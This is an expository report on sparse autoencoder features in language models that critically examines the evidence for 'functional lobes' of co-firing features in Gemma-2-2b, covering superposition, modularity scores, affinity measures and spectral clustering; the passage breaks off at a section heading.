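# Clusters of sparse autoencoder features in language models: the evidence for functional lobes

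## Neurons, features and what it means for a network to be modular

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and understanding how a model produces its output requires finding units in those numbers that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network used to find such units. It learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any given moment. An SAE feature is one entry in this longer list, together with the direction in the model's internal activity that it represents. Some SAE features have plain meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, two examples from the primer on SAEs in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026).

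A functional lobe is a large cluster of SAE features that tend to fire in the same stretches of text. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They counted how often features fired together, used those counts to group the features into a few clusters, and found one that was active mainly on mathematics and code. Features in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues compared this with animal brains, in which neurons with related functions usually sit near one another.

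Researchers care about such groups because a system is easier to understand when its parts can be studied one at a time. The search for such parts in neural networks is older than SAEs, and most of it grouped neurons. Lobes are groups of SAE features instead. Whether this change solves the problem with neurons or only shifts it to features depends on what neurons and SAE features are, and on what it means to call a network modular.

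### Neurons that respond to several things

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each output is the activation of one neuron on the given input. A neuron fires when its activation is above zero, or above some other threshold. Together, a layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

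Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, but SAEs are needed because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so you can infer very little about the text from its firing alone.

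In a transformer, the design behind current language models, neurons belong to blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These blocks take their input from the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word), and add their output back to it. The residual stream has coordinates, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that these shouldn't be called neurons. If you rotated the whole stream and undid the rotation in the weights on either side of it, every coordinate would change but the model would behave as before, so no set of axes is special. The neurons in an MLP are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Li and colleagues found their lobes in the residual stream, so they had no neurons, polysemantic or otherwise, to use instead.

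### Superposition

The best-known explanation for why training would produce polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A "feature" here is a property that the model itself is presumed to represent, such as the text being in Korean. This report calls it an underlying feature, to distinguish it from the SAE features that researchers fit afterwards, which may or may not match it.

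In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore give each of a great many features its own direction, but with some interference: when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Two overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time, and the nonlinear function can filter out the small interference that remains.

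Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, spread out as a pentagon. Five directions can't all lie along two axes, so any unit aligned with one axis will respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

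Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still responded to multiple features. They explain this with an example of one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token correctly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues point out that this result depends on the kind of loss used to train language models. SAEs are trained on squared error, which need not favour mixing in the same way, so there was some reason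 to hope that an SAE could separate features that the model's training had combined in one neuron.

### The sparse autoencoder

Li and colleagues list four assumptions behind the method. Networks compute many features of their input; each feature has a direction in activation space; features combine by simple addition; and only a few are active at once. If all of that is right, an activation vector x has the form

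$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **b** is a constant offset, the **d**ᵢ are the directions, and the strengths fᵢ are mostly zero. The problem is to find both the directions and the strengths when all you have is a large pile of x's. With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write a given x as such a sum. The demand for sparsity is what narrows them down.

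An SAE does the job with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder turns an activation vector of length n into a list **f** of length M, with M much larger than n, and the decoder turns the list back into an estimate of the original vector:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

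$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The W's are learned weight matrices and the b's are learned offsets. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of SAE feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of features, M, is its width. The function σ keeps the entries of **f** from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Lieberum and colleagues use a function called JumpReLU, which sets an entry to zero if it is below that feature's own learned threshold and leaves it unchanged if it is above.

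Training then looks for the weights that make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the L0 penalty adds λ for each active feature. Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of active features. The sum is easier to train on, but unlike the count, it increases when an active feature fires more strongly.

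The SAE's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations from a few components, and it does not depend on how the model later uses those activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. They left open whether models really are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any single model. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries of an SAE "latents" to avoid confusing them with the features a model is hypothesized to have.

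Li and colleagues took their dictionary from Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues describe in their own paper. Google DeepMind trained it on Gemma 2, a family of language models with public weights. It covers every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at three places in each layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), and three layers of the 27-billion model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The residual stream at layer 12 of the smallest model alone has SAEs of seven widths, from about 16,000 features to about a million, each at several levels of sparsity. The features of layer 12 therefore depend on which dictionary a researcher picks, and Lieberum and colleagues say that the field has no agreed measure of which one is best. Google released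 a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025; according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### A score for modularity

To find out whether a set of units falls into groups, researchers usually draw a graph. The units are the nodes, and each edge carries a weight, the affinity, that says how strongly two units are linked. A good grouping keeps most of the weight inside groups. That can't be the whole criterion, though, because a single group containing everything keeps all of it. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, dealt with this by subtracting the share that chance would put there. The result is the modularity score Q, which Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, extended to graphs whose edges have weights:

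$$Q = \sum_{c} \left( \frac{w_c}{m} - \left( \frac{K_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right)$$

The sum runs over the clusters c. w_c is the total weight of the edges inside cluster c, and m is the total weight in the whole graph. K_c is the sum, over all units in the cluster, of the weight of the edges at each unit. The squared term is the share of the weight expected inside the cluster if the edges were placed at random but every unit kept its total edge weight. Q is therefore the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share expected by chance.

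Q is zero when the whole network is one cluster, and negative when a grouping has less weight inside its clusters than chance would give. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* shows that Q tends to 1 − 1/k for k equal and completely separate clusters, so with two clusters it cannot exceed 1/2. Newman and Girvan found values between about 0.3 and 0.7 for networks with real group structure. They also warned that their algorithms produce some division of any network, even a completely random one. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) adds that the best division of a random graph may have a very high Q by chance, so a large Q is meaningful only if it is well above what random graphs of the same size reach.

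One of Newman's demonstrations used a method similar to the one used to find the lobes. He took the Reuters newswire of 17 October 2001, linked words that occurred in the same sentence, and searched the resulting graph of 71 words for the division with the highest Q. That division had 17 clusters, and the two main ones matched the day's two big stories, the invasion of Afghanistan and the anthrax letters. These clusters came from the text alone, with no neural network involved. A graph of SAE features that fire in the same texts could have clusters for the same reason. A mathematics cluster would then be evidence that some documents are about mathematics, and much weaker evidence about how the model is built.

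### Modularity among neurons

Before anyone clustered SAE features, people measured modularity on neurons, and they drew the graph in one of two ways.

Some studies used a network's weights to decide which neurons are linked, counting two neurons as linked if a strong connection joins them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied this method to a range of image classifiers and found that trained networks are often more clusterable than randomly initialised ones. A network can meet that standard and still have many strong connections between its clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, split an image classifier into two clusters and found that 0.6 of the squared weight stayed inside them, compared with 0.5 for a random split. They found similar results for a small language model,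 Pythia-70m, and describe the clusters of ordinarily trained networks as highly enmeshed.

Others built the graph by linking neurons that behave similarly. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, took this approach with 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each layer, they computed the similarity of every pair of units and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. They tried eight measures of similarity. Four are upstream measures, based on how inputs affect a pair of units, such as whether the two activations rise and fall together from one image to the next. The other four are downstream measures, based on how the pair affects the network's output or loss.

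Lange and colleagues had expected the eight measures to produce similar groupings of units. The upstream measures usually did produce groupings similar to one another's, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones, and training narrowed the gap only slightly. Units that responded to the same inputs were therefore mostly not the units that shaped the output together. These were tiny networks on an easy task, and it isn't obvious that digit recognition has a modular solution at all. But counting which features fire in the same text is also an upstream measure, so the result is a reason not to assume that it will identify groups with a common effect.

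Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network can't rely on any one of them, would lower Q. Instead, it raised Q more than any other setting they tried, because it made units behave like near-copies of each other. A layer full of duplicates is highly clusterable but has little resemblance to what an engineer would call a module. They also doubted whether Q's baseline for chance, which comes from randomly wired graphs, is right for units that are similar in function.

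### How neurons can hide clusters

None of this work settles what polysemantic neurons do to the measurement. The following is a constructed example, with no real model behind it.

A model processes equal numbers of mathematics texts and prose texts, and it has four underlying features. Features a1 and a2 fire in every mathematics text and never in prose. Features b1 and b2 fire in every prose text and never in mathematics. Link two features if they fire in the same text. The graph has two edges, a1–a2 and b1–b2, and nothing between them. Make each pair a cluster and all of the weight is inside clusters, where chance would put half of it:

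Q = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2

which is the ceiling for two clusters.

Now give the model four neurons, each of which is the sum of one a and one b:

| Neuron | Sum of | Fires in mathematics because of | Fires in prose because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | a1 + b1 | a1 | b1 |
| n2 | a1 + b2 | a1 | b2 |
| n3 | a2 + b1 | a2 | b1 |
| n4 | a2 + b2 | a2 | b2 |

Every neuron fires in every text, so every neuron co-occurs with every other. The graph is complete, with six equal edges. Split the neurons into two pairs, in any way you like, and two of the six edges are inside clusters, while chance would again put half of the weight there:

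Q = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6

No other division scores above zero, the score for keeping all four neurons in one group. A program that maximises Q would therefore report that this network has no parts, even though it contains clusters that don't show up when the network is divided by neuron.

Measuring how strongly neurons fire, not just whether they fire, doesn't reveal the clusters either. Suppose the feature strengths vary from text to text, independently of each other and with the same average and spread, and we link neurons by the covariance of their activations, one of the upstream measures Lange and colleagues used. In mathematics texts n1 varies with n2, because they share a1, and n3 varies with n4. In prose n1 varies with n3, and n2 with n4. Over all texts this gives a ring of four equal edges, and the best Q is still zero. Recovering the clusters requires undoing the mixing. A mathematics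 text produces the pattern (s, s, t, t) on the four neurons and a prose text produces (s, t, s, t). An SAE is designed to tell such patterns apart by writing each one as a sum of a few directions.

The example depends on how the neurons mix features. If each neuron had been the sum of two a's or of two b's, it would have been just as polysemantic, but the neuron graph would have split cleanly into mathematics and prose. Polysemantic neurons hide clusters only when they mix features from different clusters. How often they do this in a real language model is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting polysemantic neurons.

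### The argument for measuring on features

Spelled out, the case for looking for modules among SAE features needs four premises:

1. Neurons mix unrelated things.
2. SAE features do not.
3. SAE features are units that the model uses.
4. Features that fire together work together.

If all four hold, clusters of SAE features that fire together are working parts of the model, and a study of neurons could easily have missed them. None of the four is true by definition, and the following sections test each one against evidence.

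For several years hardly anyone disputed that individual neurons respond to unrelated things, and Peng and colleagues still present this as background in 2026. Recent work has challenged this view. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues found thousands of small groups of neurons with recognisable functions.

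Peng and colleagues say that a single concept can explain each SAE feature. Li and colleagues say only that SAE features tend to be more interpretable than neurons and fire in more consistent contexts. This weaker claim may be enough for finding clusters, because a dictionary in which some features mix concepts could still show clusters that are not visible in neurons, as long as most of the mixing is between concepts in the same cluster.

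The loss function scores only the SAE's copy of the model's activations, so it gives no guarantee that the model uses the features the SAE finds. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAE features did no better than simple baselines at detecting concepts named in advance, and worse than plain prompting at getting a model to write about a given concept. They argue that SAEs are still good for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. That may well be true, but an SAE can find interesting patterns in a model's activations without finding the parts that the model computes with.

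The inference from firing together to working together has the least support. *The Geometry of Concepts* comes close to making it true by definition, because Li and colleagues count features as functionally related if they tend to fire within the same document. A feature for the names of theorems and a feature for closing brackets in formulas both fire throughout a mathematics paper, but they need not influence each other or the same predictions. The paper's subject is enough to explain why they fire together, as the day's news was for Newman's words. In the one setting where Lange and colleagues could compare the two kinds of grouping directly, the groupings did not match.

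### Three senses of "modular"

A good deal of confusion about lobes comes from the word "modular", which can refer to three different properties of a group of features.

Firing together is a statistical property, meaning that the features in the group are active in the same stretches of text more often than chance would predict. You can establish it just by running the model on text and counting how often the features are active together. Q on the co-occurrence graph is one way to score the result.

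The features in a group lie close together geometrically when their decoder directions are similar. Li and colleagues set out to measure spatial modularity, which is present when features grouped by co-occurrence alone also lie close together. This closeness is a separate finding because co-occurrence counts do not use decoder directions.

Independence from the rest of the network is a causal property. An independent group does its job with little help from the rest, and the rest can do other jobs without it. Establishing this requires intervening on the model, because counting and measuring angles are not enough. Golechha and colleagues describe two tests for clusters of neurons. Switching off every cluster but one shows whether that cluster is sufficient for a task, and switching off only that cluster shows whether it is necessary. In an image classifier they had trained to have separable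 clusters, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster typically could not handle an example alone, even after the same kind of training.

Only this causal sense would let a researcher study a model piece by piece. Neither of the other two senses implies it, and they don't imply each other. In the constructed example, a1 and a2 always fire together, yet their directions across the four neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), are at right angles. The direction of b1, (1, 0, 1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 1/2 with that of a1, although the two features never fire in the same text. The features therefore form perfect clusters by co-occurrence, but each one's direction is closer to those of the other cluster than to its own partner's. The example doesn't establish whether a1 and a2 do any work together.

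## How the lobes were found

One can easily construct features that fire together but point in unrelated directions. Li and colleagues studied whether this happens in a real model in a paper posted in October 2024 and published in *Entropy* in March 2025. They define a lobe partition as a division of an SAE's features into k subsets based only on the features' tendency to fire within the same document, without using their positions.

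### The brain analogy

The word "lobe" comes from neuroscience. Li and colleagues give three examples of brain regions where neurons with a shared function sit close together: Broca's area, which helps produce speech; the auditory cortex, which processes sound; and the amygdala, which deals mainly with emotion. In their analogy, SAE features correspond to neurons, decoder directions to places in the brain, and firing in the same documents to having the same function.

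The paper's abstract likens the mathematics and code lobe to the functional lobes seen in fMRI images, which show the parts of a brain that are active while a person does something. This is probably the closest part of the comparison, because the lobes in the model were also found from records of activity. The journal version describes its comparisons as "playful analogies" that are not meant to be precise. The other two are to crystals and a galaxy. The "crystals" are parallelograms, such as the one formed by man, woman, king and queen, which became clearer in the model's activations after irrelevant directions such as word length were removed. The "galaxy" is the cloud of all feature directions, whose width falls off roughly as a power law from one axis to the next.

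A neuroscientist can study single neurons, groups of neurons, or groups of groups, and it isn't obvious in advance which scale will be most useful. Li and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of SAE features, so a group of features could be worth studying as a unit.

### From text to counts

Li and colleagues used a residual-stream SAE from Gemma Scope for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, near the middle of the model. The SAE has about 16,000 features, and an average of 41 are active on each token.

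The text came from the Pile, a collection that Gao, Biderman and colleagues built from 22 sources as training data for language models (*The Pile*, 2021). It contains almost 900 gigabytes of mostly English text, including web pages, books, computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. Text this varied gives features plenty of opportunity to separate by type of text. A collection of only court opinions would presumably have produced different groups.

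Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, using a single stretch of at most 1,024 tokens from each. They cut each stretch into blocks of 256 tokens, giving up to four blocks per document and 200,000 in total. A feature counts as firing if the encoder gives it a strength above 1, and two features co-occur if both fire somewhere in the same block.

Two features count as occurring together if both fire anywhere in the block, even on different tokens. A feature that fires on one token counts as much as one that fires on all 256. An average token has 41 active features, but these vary from token to token, so a whole block can have many more than 41.

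The authors chose blocks of this length to find features that fire in the same document, rather than only at the same token. The groups therefore tend to reflect the topic and type of text, and a different block length could give different groups.

The sample includes at most 1,024 tokens from each document, or about 3.5 kilobytes of text at the average that Gao and colleagues report for GPT-2's tokenizer, which differs somewhat from Gemma's. The average Wikipedia article in the Pile is about 1.1 kilobytes long and fits within this limit. The average arXiv paper is about 48 kilobytes long, so the sample covers only about 7 per cent of it. Blocks from the same document also tend to share a subject, so 200,000 blocks from 50,000 documents provide less independent evidence than 200,000 blocks from separate documents would.

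This produces a table with a row and a column for every feature. Each entry is the number of blocks in which two features both fired, and the diagonal gives the number of blocks in which each feature fired. The table covers about 130 million pairs.

### Five ways to score a pair

The raw number of blocks in which two features both fire is a poor measure of their affinity, because features that each fire in most blocks will share many of them even if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues tried five formulas for adjusting this count.

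For features i and j, let m₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both fire, m₁₀ the number in which only i fires, m₀₁ the number in which only j fires, and m₀₀ the number in which neither fires. Let N be the total number of blocks, and let nᵢ and nⱼ be the numbers in which i and j fire. The five affinities are then:

$$\text{Simple matching} = \frac{m_{11} + m_{00}}{N}$$

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11} + m_{10} + m_{01}}$$

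$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,m_{11}}{n_i + n_j}$$

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{m_{11}}{\min(n_i,\, n_j)}$$

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}\,m_{00} - m_{10}\,m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N - n_i)\,n_j\,(N - n_j)}}$$

Simple matching is the share of all blocks in which both features fire or neither does. Jaccard is the number of blocks where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. Dice divides the number of blocks where both fire by the average of the two features' totals, where a feature's total is the number of blocks in which it fires. Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard but spaces the scores differently. Overlap divides the number of blocks where both fire by the rarer feature's total, so it reaches 1 whenever the rarer feature fires only where the more common one does. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two variables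 that are each 0 or 1.

Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they were unrelated, you would expect them to share a tenth of a tenth of the blocks, or 10. The table compares such a pair with a pair that shares 50 blocks. The last column shows a different unrelated pair, in which one feature fires in 900 blocks and the other in 100, so you would expect them to share 90 blocks by chance.

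| Affinity | 100 and 100 blocks, 50 shared | 100 and 100 blocks, 10 shared (chance) | 900 and 100 blocks, 90 shared (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

Simple matching barely distinguishes the related pair from the unrelated pair with the same totals, because it counts joint absence as agreement and most of the 1,000 blocks contain neither feature. This problem gets worse as features get rarer. Two features that fire in 10 blocks each, and never in the same one, score 0.98, which is higher than the pair that shares half its blocks. In a dictionary with many rare features, simple matching therefore links rare features to one another whether or not they are related.

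Overlap is misleadingly high for very common features. The unrelated pair in the last column scores 0.90 because a feature that fires nearly everywhere will fire in most of the blocks where any other feature does.

Phi is zero for both unrelated pairs because it compares the number of shared blocks with the number expected by chance. That makes it the natural choice for this purpose, but it gives only a fairly weak link between a general feature and a rare special case of it. Suppose one feature fires in 500 of the 1,000 blocks, perhaps on any kind of code, and another fires in only 10 blocks, all among those 500, on one particular programming library. The second never fires without the first, but phi is only about 0.10. Phi can reach 1 only when two features fire in exactly the same blocks.

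Li and colleagues used phi for the lobes they labelled. They report that, of the five affinities, phi gave the closest match between lobes and decoder directions. If they chose phi for that reason, decoder directions had a small influence on the result through that choice, even though none of the five clusterings used them.

### Spectral clustering

With an affinity for every pair, the features form a graph, and the remaining task is to cut it into clusters. An obvious approach is to remove the set of edges with the least total weight that leaves the graph in separate pieces. As von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, this often just splits off one item from all the rest. A better target is the normalised cut, which compares the weight leaving each cluster with the cluster's total:

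$$\text{Ncut} = \sum_{c} \frac{\text{cut}_c}{K_c}$$

Here cut_c is the weight of the edges between cluster c and the other clusters, and K_c is the total edge weight of the cluster's features, as in the modularity score. A cluster with only one feature has a term of 1, the highest and worst possible value, because all of its edges leave the cluster.

The normalised cut (Ncut) can also be understood through a random walk that moves from feature to feature along the edges, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. With two clusters, Ncut is the probability that a walk in the first cluster leaves it in one step, plus the corresponding probability for the second. The walk therefore seldom leaves a good cluster.

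Finding the division with the lowest normalised cut is computationally intractable for large graphs. Spectral clustering looks for an approximate answer in four steps.

1. Put the affinities in a matrix W, with one row and one column per feature. Add up each row to get the feature's total edge weight, and put these totals on the diagonal of a second matrix, D. The difference L = D − W is the graph Laplacian.
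2. Solve the equation L**u** = λD**u**, and keep the k solutions with the smallest values of λ. Each solution **u** is a list with one number per feature.
3. Read the k lists side by side. Every feature now has k numbers, which make it a point in a space of k dimensions.
4. Group the points with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle.

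The second step works because of an identity for the Laplacian:

$$\mathbf{u}^{\top} L\, \mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

The sum is small when features with high affinity have similar numbers. Solutions with small λ keep this sum low relative to their overall size, so features with high affinity end up close together in step 3, where k-means can easily group them.

The four features a1, a2, b1 and b2 of the constructed mathematics-and-prose model are the simplest example of this. Their graph has only two edges, one between the a's and one between the b's. Two solutions have λ = 0, and we can take them to be (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This puts both a's at the point (1, 0) and both b's at (0, 1), so k-means separates them easily. If you add a weak edge between a2 and b1, only one solution still has λ = 0, and it gives every feature the same number. The next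 solution has a small λ and is positive on one pair and negative on the other, so the clusters are still easy to see.

Real graphs are less tidy, and the approximation isn't guaranteed to be close to the best division. Von Luxburg's tutorial describes a family of graphs shaped like ladders with some rungs missing. The best division cuts across the ladder and breaks two edges, but a closely related algorithm always cuts lengthwise, through every remaining rung. Von Luxburg says spectral clustering is popular mainly because it reduces to standard linear algebra, not because its solutions are especially good.

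Li and colleagues ran *SpectralClustering*, a program from the scikit-learn software library. The researcher has to choose k, the number of clusters, and the program divides the features into that many clusters whether or not the data contain them. With k set to three in the four-feature example, it would have to split one of the pairs.

One rule of thumb for choosing k is to look for a jump in the values of λ. If the first four are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger, the graph probably has four clusters. Von Luxburg warns that this works well when the clusters are well separated but gives ambiguous answers when they overlap. Li and colleagues instead show results for two and three clusters, vary the number in later comparisons, and do not argue that any particular number is right. They chose three as the number of clusters for one of their runs, so they are not claiming that Gemma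 has three lobes.

Phi can be negative, which is a problem because the theory of spectral clustering assumes that affinities are zero or above. Two features that each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, but never in the same block, have a phi of −0.11, and many pairs of a mathematics feature and a dialogue feature probably have negative values too. According to scikit-learn's documentation, affinities should be non-negative, but the algorithm does not check this. In describing their method, Li and colleagues mention no step that removes or shifts the negative values.

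If the negative phi values were left in, their effect is hard to predict. A negative affinity lowers the sum in the identity when the two features get different numbers, which could help separate unrelated groups. But the random-walk interpretation fails, since a probability can't be negative, and the smallest values of λ no longer have the meaning the theory gives them. The other four affinities are never negative, so their results are a useful check on any lobe found with phi.

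### Two lobes, then three

With k = 2 and phi as the affinity, Li and colleagues obtained two lobes of roughly equal size. One was active on code and mathematics, and the other on English documents. With k = 3, the code and mathematics lobe remained, and the main change was that the English lobe split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

Asking for three clusters instead of two adds another list of numbers in step 3 and runs k-means again from scratch, so all the boundaries could have moved, and the three lobes did not have to fit inside the two. The boundary around code and mathematics mostly stayed in place, which is some evidence that it is the strongest division in these data.

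The roughly equal size of the first two lobes is harder to interpret. According to Gao and colleagues, code from GitHub makes up 7.6 per cent of the Pile by size, and a set of mathematics problems from DeepMind another 1.2 per cent. Even with all the arXiv papers and everything from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the total is less than a quarter. The SAE may have a disproportionate number of features for code and mathematics. But the normalised cut also penalises lopsided divisions, which pushes the algorithm towards clusters with similar amounts of edge weight. Either could explain the near-equal split, so it doesn't establish that half of what Gemma represents at layer 12 is code and mathematics.

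Li and colleagues present the lobes on maps made with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Each dot is a feature, positioned according to its decoder direction and coloured by its lobe. The colours form large patches, which suggests that features in a lobe point in similar directions, and two statistical tests support this.

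A code and mathematics lobe appears on the maps for all five affinities. This agreement is notable because von Luxburg finds that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to changes in the graph, and the scores in the worked example show that the five affinities give very different graphs. It also makes the negative values of phi less worrying, at least for this one lobe. However, the maps were compared only by eye. All five affinities also start from the same table of counts, so a lobe produced by something about the Pile or the length of the blocks would appear under all of them.

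### Labelling the lobes

The clustering algorithm only numbers the lobes, so to find out what each one responds to, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model and again recorded which features fired in each block of 256 tokens. For each block, they calculated the proportion of each lobe's features that had fired and assigned the block to the lobe with the highest proportion.

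Using proportions keeps a large lobe from being assigned a block simply because it has more features. Suppose that in one block, 400 of the 8,000 features in one lobe fire, and 240 of the 4,000 in another. The first lobe has more active features, but they make up only 5 per cent of its total, against 6 per cent for the second, so the block is assigned to the second.

Every document in the Pile is labeled with the subset it comes from, such as GitHub or PubMed Abstracts. These labels make it possible to calculate the fraction of blocks from each type of document that went to each lobe. The results for the three-lobe division follow.

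| Lobe | Types of document on which it was most often the most active |
|---|---|
| 0 | Short text and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings |
| 1 | Scientific papers |
| 2 | Code and mathematics |

The clustering did not use the subset names, so the lobes were not guaranteed to match them. The labels indicate which differences between texts affect the counts most, but they are weaker evidence of what the features in a lobe do.

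The method records only which lobe was most active in a block. A lead of 6 per cent to 5 counts the same as a lead of 20 per cent to 1, so a seemingly clear label can rest on small differences in activity. The label also describes the lobe as a whole. Spectral clustering puts every feature in exactly one lobe, so a feature that fires on commas or on the first word of a sentence can end up in the code and mathematics lobe without being about either.

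The names of the subsets also describe their contents only roughly. Gao and colleagues describe Stack Exchange as ranging from programming to gardening to Buddhism. Their arXiv subset consists mainly of papers in mathematics, computer science and physics, written in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose backslashes and curly brackets make it look rather like source code. A lobe that is most active on code and mathematics might therefore contain more features for formal notation than for mathematical or computational ideas, and a tally by subset can't distinguish these two kinds of feature.

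The label for the dialogue lobe seems the least secure. Parliamentary proceedings in the Pile come from EuroParl, a record of the European Parliament in 21 languages. If the lobe is active on them, it may be because they contain speech, because much of the text is not in English, or both. The sample may also have included few such documents. EuroParl documents are long but few, and so are the chat logs in the Ubuntu IRC subset. Going by the sizes Gao and colleagues report, 10,000 documents drawn in the Pile's proportions would include around 850 from GitHub, but only about six from EuroParl and one from Ubuntu IRC. At four blocks per document, that is about 25 blocks of parliamentary proceedings and four of chat. Unless Li and colleagues deliberately sampled more from the small subsets, their two named examples of dialogue are based on very little text, while the evidence that a lobe is active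 on code is based on much more.

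## Do features that fire together also point in similar directions?

In the constructed mathematics-and-prose model, features that always fired together had directions at right angles. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares features from SAEs trained at the same place in a model. It proves that two such features can have the same direction but never fire together, or fire in exact proportion but have directions at right angles, even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

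Li and colleagues tried in two ways to reject the null hypothesis that features which often fire together are spread evenly through activation space. They clustered the features a second time, and they trained a classifier.

### Clustering by direction

For the clustering test, Li and colleagues ran spectral clustering again on the same features, this time using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions as the affinity. Every feature then has two labels, one from co-occurrence and one from direction. They measured how well the labels match with adjusted mutual information (AMI):

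$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E[I]}$$

I is the mutual information, or how much knowing a feature's direction cluster reduces uncertainty about its lobe. E[I] is the average of I when the labels are shuffled at random. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two clusterings, or how uncertain each label is with no other information. AMI is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they match only as well as chance.

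Values between 0 and 1 are easy to misread, because AMI rises slowly at first. Here is what it comes to in the simplest case, where both clusterings split a large number of features into two equal halves:

| Features whose two labels match | AMI |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 64% | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

Li and colleagues show the AMI only on plots and don't give the values in the text. One plot covers clusterings with up to about 1,000 clusters. The last mark on its AMI scale is 0.2, so the two clusterings were far from identical at every number of clusters. On the plot behind their main significance figure, the last mark is 0.06. The caption omits the number of lobes, which was probably two, judging by the classifier. With two equal lobes, an AMI of 0.06 would mean that about 64 per cent of features had matching labels.

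### Predicting the lobe from the direction

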